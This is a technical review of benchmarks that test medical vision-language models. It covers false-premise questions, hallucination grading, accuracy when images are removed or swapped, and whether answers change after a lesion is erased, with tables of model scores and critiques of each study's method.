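| Qwen3-VL-4B | 64.8 | 97.6 | 74.8 | 19.6 | 64.2 |
| MedGemma-27B | 51.2 | 86.0 | 70.0 | 21.2 | 57.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 46.8 | 56.4 | 54.0 | 18.4 | 43.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 42.8 | 48.8 | 52.0 | 17.6 | 40.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 55.6 | 80.8 | 20.0 | 3.6 | 40.0 |
| MedGemma-4B | 51.2 | 52.4 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 27.0 |
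| Qwen2-VL-2B | 51.2 | 24.0 | 10.8 | 0.8 | 21.7 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 22.8 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 7.5 |
| **Mean** | **51.3** | **64.8** | **45.9** | **15.8** | |

The low scores for explicit suggestions are the most worrying result. Even the best model got only 38.0%, although a false claim might seem easier to spot when the user states it openly. Qwen3-VL-8B rejected 92.0% of the implied falsehoods, so it can challenge a question. Cao and Peng think an explicit claim may override the evidence of the image.

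Cao and Peng ranked all ten models on each of the 20 combinations of modality and question type and found no statistically significant difference among the top four in the table. With only 20 combinations, though, such a test will detect only fairly large differences.

Mean accuracy was 48.3% on MRI, 45.8% on CT, 45.2% on chest X-rays, 42.6% on ECGs and 40.4% on pathology. These scores probably understate the models' weakness on ECGs, because the ECG set is easier. Only 31 of its 197 items are false suggestions, compared with 60 of the 222 CT items. Given the mean score for each question type, this mix alone would produce about 48% on ECGs and 44% on CT, but the models scored lower on ECGs than on CT.

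Multi-Med came out in November 2026 but mostly tests older models. GPT-4o, the only commercial one, dates from 2024, and LLaVA-1.5 from 2023. The table is therefore better evidence of which traps are hard than of how often the leading models of late 2026 fail them. Qwen3-VL did much better than Qwen2-VL on false premises, which suggests that such scores can go out of date quickly.

### Grading errors by severity

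All of these tests count every wrong answer equally. Med-HallMark, the benchmark in *Detecting and Evaluating Medical Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, instead grades errors by severity, using the paper's MediHall Score. Besides the levels for invented disease and for a wrong size or location, the scale has two levels for less serious errors. Minor errors, such as naming the wrong modality, score 0.8, and errors caused by a misleading question score 0.6.

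The benchmark has 7,341 samples, including 1,320 with a false premise. One example question asks what could explain the abnormal features of the heart on a CT scan that does not include the heart. Another 1,350 samples begin with a statement that the model's medical knowledge is limited, to test whether this makes its answers more careful. The statement made little difference to the four models compared, changing their scores by 0.02 at most.

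The 0.6 level is hard to defend on clinical grounds because the scale mixes how much harm an error could do with how much the question contributed to it. If a model reports a pneumothorax unprompted in a patient who has only an effusion, it gets 0.2. If a user asks how large the pneumothorax is and the model replies "small", the error seems to score 0.6, although the patient faces the same risk of an unnecessary chest tube.

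A report's MediHall Score is the average of its sentences' scores, so adding harmless sentences can raise it. A report on a normal image with three harmless sentences and one that invents a disease scores (1 + 1 + 1 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.75. Six more harmless sentences raise the score to 0.9, although the invented disease is still there. MiniGPT-4 scored 0.88 for reports, the best result of any model in 2024, but only 0.38 for answering questions. The paper explains that models not trained on reports often write sentences like "the lungs and heart are clearly visible", which are true but clinically useless.

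### Sorting errors by cause

The severity of an error doesn't tell developers how to fix it. Chang, Kass-Hout and colleagues (2025), in *MedHEval*, divided 15,976 question-answer pairs among three possible causes:

- **Visual misreading.** The model describes something that the image does not show, such as an enlarged heart.
- **Missing knowledge.** The model recognises a consolidation (an area where fluid or other material has filled the lung's air spaces) but names asthma as a possible cause.
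- **Conflict with context.** The model ignores the patient's history. One question describes an opacity at the base of the right lung and a history of pneumonia in the left lower lobe, and asks whether the two are likely to be related. The key says "yes".

The answer key for that last example is debatable, since the opacity and the pneumonia are in opposite lungs. GPT-4 wrote the context questions from reports and clinical notes, so some of the errors in this category may be mistakes in the answer key.

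Chang and colleagues then tried seven remedies from research on everyday images, all of which change how a trained model generates text, without further training. VCD, M3ID and PAI try to make the model rely more on the image and less on the preceding words. AVISC and DAMRO correct for excessive attention to a few parts of the image. OPERA and DoLa adjust how the language model chooses its words.

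Three of seven remedies for hallucination made LLaVA-Med-1.5, a medical model, more accurate on closed questions about visual features in chest X-rays. Its accuracy rose from 68.4% to 74.2% with OPERA, 73.1% with PAI and 71.4% with DoLa, and fell with the other four. On a mixture of X-rays, CT and MRI, the best gain was only 1.5 percentage points.

The remedies did not work as well on other tasks. When the original LLaVA-Med wrote reports, 20.9% of its findings did not appear in the reference report. OPERA lowered this to 16.4%, but PAI, which had helped with closed questions, raised it to 27.3%. For closed knowledge questions, only OPERA helped consistently. For context questions, all seven remedies made LLaVA-Med worse, and three helped LLaVA-Med-1.5 slightly. This makes sense, because more attention to the image cannot supply a medical fact that the model never learned.

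These results concern models that are now old, but the method can mislabel the causes of errors in newer models too. Chang and colleagues assign a cause of error to each question in advance, so they count a wrong answer to a knowledge question as missing knowledge even if the model misread the image.

### Replacing one reasoning step at a time

In *ClinHallu*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested where a model's reasoning goes wrong. They took 7,031 questions from four existing datasets and asked each model to write out its reasoning in three stages: recognition (what the image shows), recall (the relevant medical facts) and integration (how the two lead to an answer). They then replaced a stage with a reference version and had the model continue from there. If a correct description of the image turns a wrong answer into a right one, the model's own description probably caused the error.

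In one case, a model had to identify which muscle caused a teenage boy's injury at a track competition, using his hip X-ray. The X-ray shows a fragment of bone torn away where the rectus femoris, a thigh muscle, attaches to the pelvis. Qwen2.5-VL-7B described a fracture of the femoral neck (the top of the thigh bone) and chose the gluteus medius, a hip muscle. When Yang and colleagues supplied the correct facts about where each muscle attaches, it still chose the gluteus medius because it was still reasoning about the wrong fracture. When they also supplied a correct description of the image, it chose the rectus femoris.

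Averaged over 11 models, the replacements raised accuracy by these percentage points:

| Source of the questions | Recognition replaced | Recall replaced | Both replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA (expert-level questions) | 13.8 | 33.4 | 43.4 |
| MedFrameQA (several images per question) | 13.2 | 15.7 | 24.7 |
| PathVQA | 12.7 | 12.3 | 22.1 |
| VQA-RAD | 15.5 | 4.6 | 20.0 |

The main difficulty is reading the image in VQA-RAD and medical knowledge in MedXpertQA. Models rarely failed at integration. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model, answered 80.1% of questions correctly across the four sets. It made recognition errors on 25.8% of questions, recall errors on 4.0% and integration errors on 2.3%. For Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model from 2026, the rates were 41.9%, 18.7% and 4.8%.

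The same data show that a model can answer correctly even when it misdescribes the image. On VQA-RAD, Qwen3-VL-32B answered 78.6% of questions correctly but made an error in describing the image on 47.8%. These add up to 126.4%, so it must have done both on at least 26.4% of the questions. A benchmark that scores only the answer would count all of these as successes.

The reference stages are the weak point. Another Qwen model wrote them, and software kept those that had the right format and supported the correct answer. Reasoning that passes both checks can still misdescribe the image. Two people with medical backgrounds reviewed a tenth of the benchmark and agreed with the automatic judge on about 90% or more of its decisions, but this validates the judge, not the reference text. A reference stage may also reveal too much of the answer, as when a description mentions a bone fragment at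 a particular spot on the pelvis.

*Med-StepBench* (2026) applies a similar approach to cancer scans that combine PET and CT, with over a million image-statement pairs in four diagnostic stages. It found that models were especially likely to accept intermediate explanations that were clinically plausible but wrong.

### Why did the medical models do worse?

On Multi-Med, LLaVA-Med-7B scored 7.5% overall, while the general-purpose LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 40.3%. Among four-billion-parameter models, MedGemma scored 27.0% and the general-purpose Qwen3-VL scored 64.2%. It seems odd that medical training would make a model worse at a medical test.

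Most of the gap comes from the trap questions. MedGemma-4B trailed Qwen3-VL-4B by 13.6 points on baseline questions, but by 45.2 points on mismatched images and 72.4 points on false premises. Cao and Peng suggest that medical fine-tuning can add knowledge while making a model less robust. Gu and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2024. CheXagent, a model trained on chest X-rays, scored 54.0% on ordinary diagnostic questions, compared with 18.6% for GPT-4V, but when the premise was false it scored 18.2%, compared with 35.6% for GPT-4V.

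The comparison on Multi-Med cannot isolate the effect of medical training, because MedGemma and Qwen3-VL come from different companies and differ in many other ways. MedGemma-27B also rejected 70.0% of false premises, so a medically trained model can do reasonably well. On Yang and colleagues' questions, MedGemma-4B made errors in describing 51.1% of the images, compared with 60.5% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model twice its size. Medical training may well have improved MedGemma-4B's reading of images, but the model does not reliably reject questions with false premises, perhaps because ordinary medical training data contain few of them.

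If so, adding such questions to the training data should help, and there is some evidence that it does. *MedHallTune* (Yan, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write over a million training examples for medical images. About half contain a false claim: an object that is not in the image, a wrong attribute of a real object, or a distorted medical fact. The rest are ordinary questions, included so that models would not simply learn to answer "no". After training on this set, LLaVA-Med-1.5's clinical accuracy score rose from 5.03 to 5.91 out of 10 on questions with false claims, and from 6.27 to 6.67 on ordinary ones. Training on both kinds of example worked better than training on either kind alone. The size of the gain is less certain, since GPT-4o both wrote the test questions and graded the answers.

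## How much of a benchmark can be answered without the image?

Qwen3-VL-32B described the image wrongly but still gave the right answer on at least a quarter of the VQA-RAD questions Yang and colleagues used. These right answers may come partly from luck and partly from clues in the wording. The most direct check is to ask the same questions without the images. Asadi and colleagues did this in March 2026 with the leading models of late 2025, which newer ones have since replaced.

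### Describing images that nobody sent

Asadi and colleagues' first test, Phantom-0, has 200 open-ended questions about images, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" The questions cover 20 categories, from brain MRI to licence plates, with ten questions in each. They sent each question with no image and no further instructions. GPT-5 then classified each reply as a mirage unless the reply mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty.

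Every model tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described images that were not provided in over 60% of cases on average. Gemini 3 Pro reported a large stroke on a nonexistent brain scan. Asked to name the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle.

The mirage rate depended heavily on the prompt. When the researchers added a standard instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90–100% of the time. Mirages were less common in the models' chat apps than through the programming interfaces that developers use, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the message removed that difference. Hospital software could easily cause the same problem by sending a fixed message like this even when the image fails to upload.

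To see which diseases a model invents, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image without providing any image, 200 times for each kind. "Normal" and "no diagnosis" were among the most common answers, but more answers named a disease. Many of these diseases were serious, such as melanoma or a heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

The researchers call this a bias towards disease, but they don't compare it with how often the model diagnoses disease in real images. They also asked the model for a "final diagnosis" and falsely told it that an image was attached. Still, a made-up diagnosis of a heart attack could send a healthy patient to the emergency room, however common heart attacks are in real ECGs.

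### The mirage score

Asadi and colleagues then removed the images from existing benchmarks and calculated

mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images

A model that gets 60% with the images and 45% without them has a mirage score of 75%. Across six benchmarks, three medical and three general, the four models averaged 70–80%. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones towards the upper end. A summary in NDTV's *AI May Be Guessing X-Ray Results, Not Reading Them* reported the 70–80% as accuracy rather than as a share of the accuracy with images, which makes the result sound more alarming.

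The mirage score doesn't correct for lucky guesses. The version of VQA-RAD in this study has 430 yes-or-no questions. A model that gets 70% right with the images and guesses at random without them would have a mirage score of about 50 ÷ 70 = 71%, even though it found no clues in the text.

Asadi and colleagues also state that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them. Their own counts contradict this for Gemini 3 Pro. On MicroVQA, a benchmark of microscope images, it answered 335 of 1,042 questions (32.2%) correctly without images and 68.8% with them, a gain of nearly 37 points. On MedXpertQA-MM, the image questions of MedXpertQA, it got 37.9% without images and gained 39.9 points with them. The counts may come from a run with different prompts. Just naming the benchmark in the prompt raised this model's accuracy without images on both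 tests.

### Telling the model to guess

In another experiment, the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, it did worse in 23, better in five and the same in two.

Asadi and colleagues suggest that when a model behaves as if it had an image, it uses hidden patterns in the benchmark that it doesn't use when told to guess. But the new instruction also asked for a written reason, and it contradicted the rest of the prompt, which still told the model to answer from the image. Either change could have lowered the model's accuracy, which would be a simpler explanation.

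Benchmark builders, including MicroVQA's, have asked models to guess in order to find questions that don't need the image. Under both explanations, this method will miss some of those questions.

### The text-only model that beat the residents

A model can find many more clues after training on similar questions. The text-only model that beat the residents on ReXVQA was Qwen2.5-3B, a small model released about nine months before the benchmark. Asadi and colleagues trained it on 100,000 of the public questions. On the held-out test, it outscored the residents by more than 10% on average and beat every frontier model in the comparison.

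Pal and colleagues classify 36.5% of ReXVQA's report-based questions as being about absent findings. Radiologists write "no pneumothorax" in many reports, so a model that has seen thousands of these questions could learn that "pneumothorax" is often the right answer to "Which of these is absent?"

The residents had no such practice, and the frontier models probably had much less. The experiment shows that the clues in ReXVQA's wording are enough to outscore both groups, but it doesn't show that any frontier model used them to get its score.

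Exam questions have the same weakness. *MedQA-MM* (2026) trained a model on questions and answer options without images. The model got 87.8% on image questions from AMBOSS, a study platform for medical students, and 56.1% on the Image Challenge, a quiz from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). A second model that saw only the answer options got 33.0% and 34.5%.

### What B-Clean removes

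Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean. They run every model in a comparison without images, remove each question that at least one of them answers correctly, and test the models with images on what remains. An optional further step trains a text-only model and removes the questions it can answer too, but they left this out when they produced the following results:

| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
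|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 1,042 → 240 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 → 514 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 → 428 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

It would be easy to conclude that 77% of MicroVQA doesn't need the image and that GPT-5.1's real score is 15.4%. Neither conclusion follows.

MicroVQA's questions have five options, so a random guess is wrong 80% of the time. Three models guessing independently would all be wrong on 0.8³ = 51% of the questions. B-Clean would remove the other 49%, which at least one model guessed correctly, even if the text contained no clues. With ten models, it would remove 89%.

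The actual models did better than random guessing, with 456, 468 and 335 correct answers. If these were spread independently over the questions, the number left would be

1,042 × (1 − 0.438) × (1 − 0.449) × (1 − 0.322) ≈ 219

In fact, 240 were left. If MicroVQA had a large group of questions that any model could answer from the text, the three models would have answered the same ones correctly, and many more questions would have remained. The models' scores are too high for pure luck, but any clues they found seem to have helped each of them on different questions. On MedXpertQA-MM, the same calculation gives an expected 354 remaining questions, but there were 514, so the models more often answered the same questions correctly.

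The filter can also push scores below chance, because every remaining question is one that GPT-5.1 got wrong without the image. If the model can't interpret an image and repeats its earlier answer, it is wrong again. If it did this on every question, it would score zero. GPT-5.1's score of 15.4% is below the 20% expected from random guessing, but this doesn't mean that the images misled it.

Filtering also raises the share of wrong answers in the answer key. If 30 of the 1,042 answers were wrong and no model happened to match them, all 30 would remain, and their share would rise from 3% to 12.5%.

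Many of the questions that B-Clean removes do test vision. GPT-5.1 answered about 641 MicroVQA questions correctly with images, but only 37 of these were among the 240 that B-Clean kept. The other 604 or so were among the 802 it removed, where GPT-5.1 answered 456 correctly without images. Images therefore added about 148 correct answers on the removed questions, out of 185 added overall.

Asadi and colleagues warn that the filtered scores are not absolute and should only be used to compare the models that went through the filter. They note that the ranking changed on two benchmarks, but GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differ by only about ten questions on the filtered MedXpertQA-MM and five on the filtered MMMU-Pro, so chance could easily reverse their order. GPT-5.1's loss of its eight-point lead on MMMU-Pro is more notable.

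### Are medical tests less visual than general ones?

Researchers can also replace the image with a different one instead of removing it. Zafar, Murali and colleagues did this in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (July 2026), using 500 questions from each of six medical and four general benchmarks. Replacing the image lowered scores by at most 6.5 percentage points on the medical benchmarks and by 48 to 61 points on the general ones, which include questions about photographs and charts.

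Part of the gap comes from lower starting scores. A model can't lose 61 points unless it starts at 61% or higher, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the four models tested, averaged 56.5% on four of the medical benchmarks in a smaller test. On MedXpertQA, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues measured 22.6% for the same model. Guessing gives 20%, so the score has little room to fall, whether or not the model uses the images.

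The answer format probably also affects how often a model is right with the wrong image. On a yes-or-no question, it still has a 50% chance. A question about a chart may ask for a number, and a different chart will rarely give the same number.

The choice of replacement image may matter even more. Zafar and colleagues used CLIP, a model that measures how alike two images are, to find a similar image whose own question had a different answer. Suppose the original question is "Is there a pleural effusion?" and the answer is "yes". The replacement could be a similar X-ray paired with the question "Which lung has the nodule?" and the answer "right". The answers differ, but the second patient may also have an effusion, in which case "yes" is still correct.

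Some exchanges may not have changed the image. Zafar and colleagues selected image pairs for training in the same way, and the similarity of those pairs averaged 0.97 and went as high as 1.00, the value for identical images. Medical datasets often have several questions about one image, so the software could have paired an image with itself.

Results from the same group suggest that scores fall more when the replacement images are less similar to the originals. In an earlier paper, *Beyond Accuracy*, Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026) replaced each image with a random one from the same benchmark. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score fell by an average of 12.7 points over four medical benchmarks and by 25 points on PMC-VQA.

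Even these figures are uncertain. The July paper gives the same averages for all three models that appear in both papers, but it says the altered images were made by cutting the originals into squares and rearranging them. Presumably at least one of the papers describes the altered images incorrectly.

All four models in the July comparison have 3 or 7 billion parameters, so it can't show whether frontier models have the same gap. Larger models don't necessarily rely more on the image. Without images, the 9-billion-parameter version of *PathoJev* (2026), a pathology model, fell from 94.6% to 62.1% on PathVQA, while the 27-billion-parameter version fell only from 95.1% to 86.2%.

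Medical benchmarks may well depend less on images than general ones do, since even a 25-point loss is far below 48. But the difference between 6.5 and 48 points is not a good measure of how much less they depend on them.

### Rewarding a model for changing its answer

Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers can make a model less dependent on images. Zafar and colleagues tested a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that another team had trained this way on medical image questions. It scored 58.8% with images and 54.8% without them, a drop of four points, compared with 22 points for the original model.

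Their own version, CORAL, adds a reward for responding to the image. During training, it answers each question twice, once with the real image and once with a similar one. It receives 1 point if its answer to the real image is correct and another 0.5 if the two answers differ. The results on 400 questions were mixed:

| | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | CORAL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with the real image | 56.5% | 63.3% |
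| Correct with no image | 34.5% | 50.8% |
| Same answer with the real and the shuffled image | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Wrong with the real image, right with the shuffled one | 14.0% | 6.0% |

Accuracy rose by 6.7 points (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 12.5). It rose by 15 points on PMC-VQA, one of the training datasets, and fell by 5 points on PathVQA, a drop small enough that it could be due to chance.

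Zafar and colleagues call the last row of the table the "visual hallucination rate" and present its fall as CORAL's other main success. But an answer can count towards this rate only if it changes when the image does, and CORAL changed its answers on 30.2% of questions, down from 48.2%. If the same share of changes had gone from wrong to right as before, this alone would have lowered the rate to about 8.8%. That drop is roughly two thirds of the improvement.

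The CORAL paper acknowledges that the model gives the same answer more often when the image changes, the opposite of what it was trained to do. The reward may partly explain this. If the similar image also shows an effusion, a model that correctly answers "yes" both times gets 1 point, while one that wrongly switches to "no" gets 1.5.

### Replacing one disease with another

Swapping a question's image is more informative if someone checks that the new image changes the correct answer. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) did this for 40 NEJM questions in *The Illusion of Readiness*, a Microsoft study. They replaced each image with one showing a disease from the wrong options, which made that option correct. An image that changes the correct answer to the same question is called a counterfactual image.

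GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%, when Gu and colleagues at Microsoft replaced each image with one that matched a different answer option. They take the drop as a sign that the models rely on memorised links between images and answers. However, they counted the new option as correct, so a model that ignored the images would have kept choosing the old diagnosis and scored close to zero. GPT-5 chose the new diagnosis about half the time, so it must have used the images on many of the questions. The replacement images came from a Google image search, and the team acknowledge that these may have been harder to interpret than the originals.

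Their tests without images give stronger evidence of shortcuts. They selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image, many of which consist of little more than "What is the diagnosis?" GPT-5 still answered 37.7% correctly without the images, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

When the researchers reordered the options, GPT-5's score without images fell to 32.0%. When they replaced all four wrong options with ones from unrelated questions, it fell to exactly 20%, the score expected from guessing. The original set of options must therefore have contained a clue. One plausible explanation is that GPT-5 had seen these questions in training, since many are online, and recognised the list. With images, the unrelated options made the questions easier, and its score rose from 66.3% to 90.9%.

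### Why the studies disagree

Baghbanzadeh and colleagues replaced every image in their benchmark, OpenMedReason-Bench, with a blank one. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 54.9%, and all five models they tested kept about 75% of their original accuracy. They present this as confirmation that text alone is not enough to solve the benchmark. Asadi and colleagues found almost the same ratio on other benchmarks, but treat it as evidence that most questions don't need the image.

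Baghbanzadeh and colleagues also scored the models' written reasoning against a checklist of observations, medical facts and logical steps. With blank images, the scores for medical facts fell by 19–26%, while those for observations fell by 41–76%. Gemini 3 Flash still kept about half its score for observations, and many of the features it described without the image matched the real one. Correct visual details in a model's reasoning therefore don't prove that it used the image.

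For multiple-choice questions, a fairer ratio subtracts the score expected from guessing:

(accuracy without images − chance) ÷ (accuracy with images − chance)

The questions in all the tests below have five options, so random guessing would score 20% on average. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues, 2025) uses 60 questions from an Italian medical exam, chosen because they seemed to require the image.

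| Test | Model | With images | Without | Simple ratio | Ratio above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian exam | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.8% | 77.2% | 93% | 91% |
| NEJM, 743 questions | GPT-5 | 80.9% | 67.6% | 84% | 78% |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 57% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| NEJM, 175 selected questions | GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% | 57% | 38% |

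The correction barely changes the ratio for the Italian exam but lowers it by about a third for the 175 selected NEJM questions. Some of the remaining variation comes from how much the text reveals. Exam questions often include the patient's age, symptoms and history, which may be enough for a diagnosis. In *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026), models generally did better without the image than without the question text.

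Short questions about a scan reveal much less about the answer. *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025) found that without images, models got about 25% on its four-option questions, which is no better than guessing. On open-ended questions from VQA-RAD and SLAKE, they got 11.5% to 33% right. These results are compatible with VQA-RAD's high mirage score, because Asadi and colleagues used only its yes-or-no questions. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) likewise found that a text-only model got 55.3% on chest X-ray questions where always answering "No" would get 52.0%.

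A model's accuracy can fall without images because it refuses to answer, so a large fall doesn't always mean that it relies on images to find its answers. On the Italian exam, GPT-4o lost 27.9 points with blank images, while the other three models lost between 2.4 and 8.5. Felizzi and colleagues call this the strongest visual grounding of the four, but also report that much of the fall came from refusals. On the 175 NEJM questions, refusals brought GPT-4o's score down to 3.4%. Refusing is the right response to a missing image, but it doesn't show how well the model reads an image when it has one.

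A benchmark that models can't solve from text doesn't necessarily measure visual skill. On *NeuroQA* (2026), a benchmark of brain MRI scans, always giving the most common answer for each type of question scored 49.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 47.5% with the scans. Two clinicians averaged 48.9% on a sample of 100 questions, so it is unclear whether the models fail to read the scans or the scans lack the information needed to answer the questions.

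## Does the answer change when the finding is removed from the image?

Suppose a model correctly answers "yes" when a user asks whether the X-ray with the small left effusion shows an effusion. It may have detected the fluid, picked up signs of a portable X-ray machine, which hospitals mostly use for sicker patients, or learned that the answer to this question is usually "yes". Accuracy on unaltered images doesn't distinguish these explanations, because each leads to the same answer. Removing the whole image removes both the fluid and the signs of the machine, so it doesn't show which one the model used. A better test is to remove only the fluid and see whether the answer changes.

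*Do 3D CT Vision-language Models See the Nodule?* (Koser, Kirscher and colleagues, 2026) reports that CT-CHAT, a model for chest CT, fails such a test. The model tends to give "yes" a higher score for scans with a lung nodule than for scans without one. Its AUC, the probability that a random scan with a nodule outscores a random scan without one, was 0.71, where guessing gives 0.5. When the researchers replaced the nodules with normal lung from the same scan, the AUC was still 0.71. Something else in those scans must have raised the scores, perhaps other findings that tend to accompany nodules, but the researchers did not test what it was.

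### Exchanging the image or part of it

Earlier tests swapped images rather than editing them. *MediConfusion* (Sepehri, Fabian and colleagues, 2024) contains 176 pairs of radiology images. The images in each pair share a question and two answer options but have different correct answers. They look different to a person, but a medical image encoder represents them as nearly identical. As in ProbMed, a model gets credit only if both answers are right, so random guessing scores 25%.

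Every model in the original 2024 comparison scored below 25%. GPT-4o answered both images correctly in 33 pairs, or 18.75%. Its other published scores imply that it gave the same answer to both images in 132 pairs and got both wrong in 11, so its low score came mostly from repeating its answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash later reached 29.55%, and *DoubleTake* (2026) still uses the paired score as its main measure. But the images in a pair can differ in many ways, so a correct pair doesn't show which part of the image the model used.

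In *Localizing Before Answering*, Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2025) replaced a single region of a chest X-ray. Their benchmark, HEAL-MedVQA, uses questions that a model has correctly answered "yes", such as "Does the left lower lung have pneumonia?" They blend in the same region from a patient with a different diagnosis and count how often the answer changes to "no". On images from MIMIC-CXR, it changed for 41.0% of Gemini 1.5's answers, 55.7% of GPT-4o's and 69.6% of LLaVA-Med's. LLaVA-Med had an advantage because the researchers had fine-tuned it on the benchmark's training questions. The test also has no control for the editing itself, so a model that answered "no" to any X-ray with a visible seam would score 100%.

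In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues replaced each X-ray with another patient's, once with the same label for the finding and once with the opposite label. A model that reads the finding should keep its answer after a same-label swap and change it after an opposite-label swap. Gemma-4-26B, the most accurate of the five vision-language models they tested, kept 77.7% of its correct answers after same-label swaps but changed only 53.6% after opposite-label swaps. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 13.6% after same-label swaps and 15.0% after opposite-label swaps, so its changes had little to do with the finding. LLaVA-Med always answered "yes", so neither swap changed its answers.

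They also placed a black rectangle over the region that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. Gemma-4-26B changed 29.8% of its correct answers, compared with 9.6% when the rectangle covered a region of the same size elsewhere. The low rate may not indicate weak visual grounding, because two radiologists who read a sample of the same masked images changed only 38.4% and 13.3% of their own correct answers. The marked box often didn't contain all the evidence. Two radiologists who reviewed 120 boxes judged that only 58 and 47 covered the finding's main location. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that a more faithful test would use images edited to remove the finding and otherwise look normal.

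### Erasing the lesion

Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues ran such a test in November 2026 (*Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*). Their benchmark, MedScope-Bench, has 219 images with a lesion that experts had outlined and 288 without one, for a total of 507 cases. The images come from colonoscopy, chest X-ray, breast ultrasound, MRI and CT. The researchers excluded tiny lesions, lesions that covered more than a fifth of the image, and 623 diffuse chest findings, so the test covers only lesions that software can plausibly erase.

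Each lesion appears in three versions of the image, all with the same question, such as "Is there a polyp in this image?"

- **Original:** the unaltered image.
- **Erased:** software fills in the lesion and a narrow margin around it with plausible tissue.
- **Control edit:** the same software fills in a region of the same shape elsewhere and leaves the lesion untouched.

A model can answer that the finding is present or absent, refer the case, or ask for a better image. Gurram and colleagues count a lesion as "denied" if the model answers "absent" or refers the case. Their main measure is the evidence sensitivity gap (ESG):

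ESG = share of erased images denied − share of control-edited images denied

The team also trained its own small model, MedScope-4B, on images of this kind. It denied 90.4% of lesions after erasure and 14.6% after a control edit, which gives an ESG of 0.904 − 0.146 = 0.758. The subtraction removes any credit for strategies that ignore the lesion:

| Strategy | Denied after erasure | Denied after control edit | ESG |
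|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "present" | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Always answer "absent" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Always refer | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Answer "absent" whenever the image looks edited | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Answer according to the lesion alone | 0% if the erasure fails, 100% if it works | 0% | 0 to 1 |

The share of erased lesions that a model still reports would be misleading on its own. Qwen2.5-VL-7B reported only 5.5% of them, but it was also correct on only 14.4% of the images in which the lesion was intact. Its ESG was 0.146.

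### Results for nine commercial models

Gurram and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in autumn 2026. In the table, "lesion images correct" covers both the originals and the control edits.

| Model | Lesion images correct | Finding reported after erasure | Finding reported on lesion-free images | ESG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 41.1% | 9.0% | 0.470 |
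| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.0% | 48.4% | 16.7% | 0.402 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 51.6% | 26.7% | 0.384 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.9% | 51.6% | 25.7% | 0.342 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.6% | 52.1% | 23.3% | 0.342 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.3% | 53.9% | 23.6% | 0.329 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 88.8% | 58.9% | 30.9% | 0.324 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6% | 58.9% | 27.8% | 0.306 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.8% | 61.6% | 27.8% | 0.269 |
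| MedScope-4B | 84.9% | 9.6% | 7.6% | 0.758 |

The nine commercial models were correct on 82.9% to 88.8% of lesion images but still reported the finding on 41.1% to 61.6% of the images from which it had been erased. GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest accuracy on lesion images but the third-lowest ESG of the nine. With 219 erased images, sampling error alone is about ±6.5 percentage points for each rate, so the ranking of the models in the middle is unreliable.

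Some of the answers counted as wrong may be correct, because the question in 105 of the 219 cases was generic, such as "Is there an abnormality?", and "yes" is correct if the image shows another abnormality. For the 114 questions that named the finding, the models still reported it in 37.7% to 53.5% of cases after it was erased.

Changing the prompts and settings did not solve the problem. The team tested Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on 150 cases with a cautionary prompt, solved examples, the highest reasoning setting and the highest image resolution. Under every condition, the models reported at least 36.8% of the erased lesions.

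The models reported a finding in 9.0% to 30.9% of unedited lesion-free images, so the percentages for edited images don't mean that they would invent a lesion in half of healthy patients. But the unedited images may be easier to recognise as normal. The lesion-free colonoscopy images, for example, show standard landmarks rather than the places where polyps had been.

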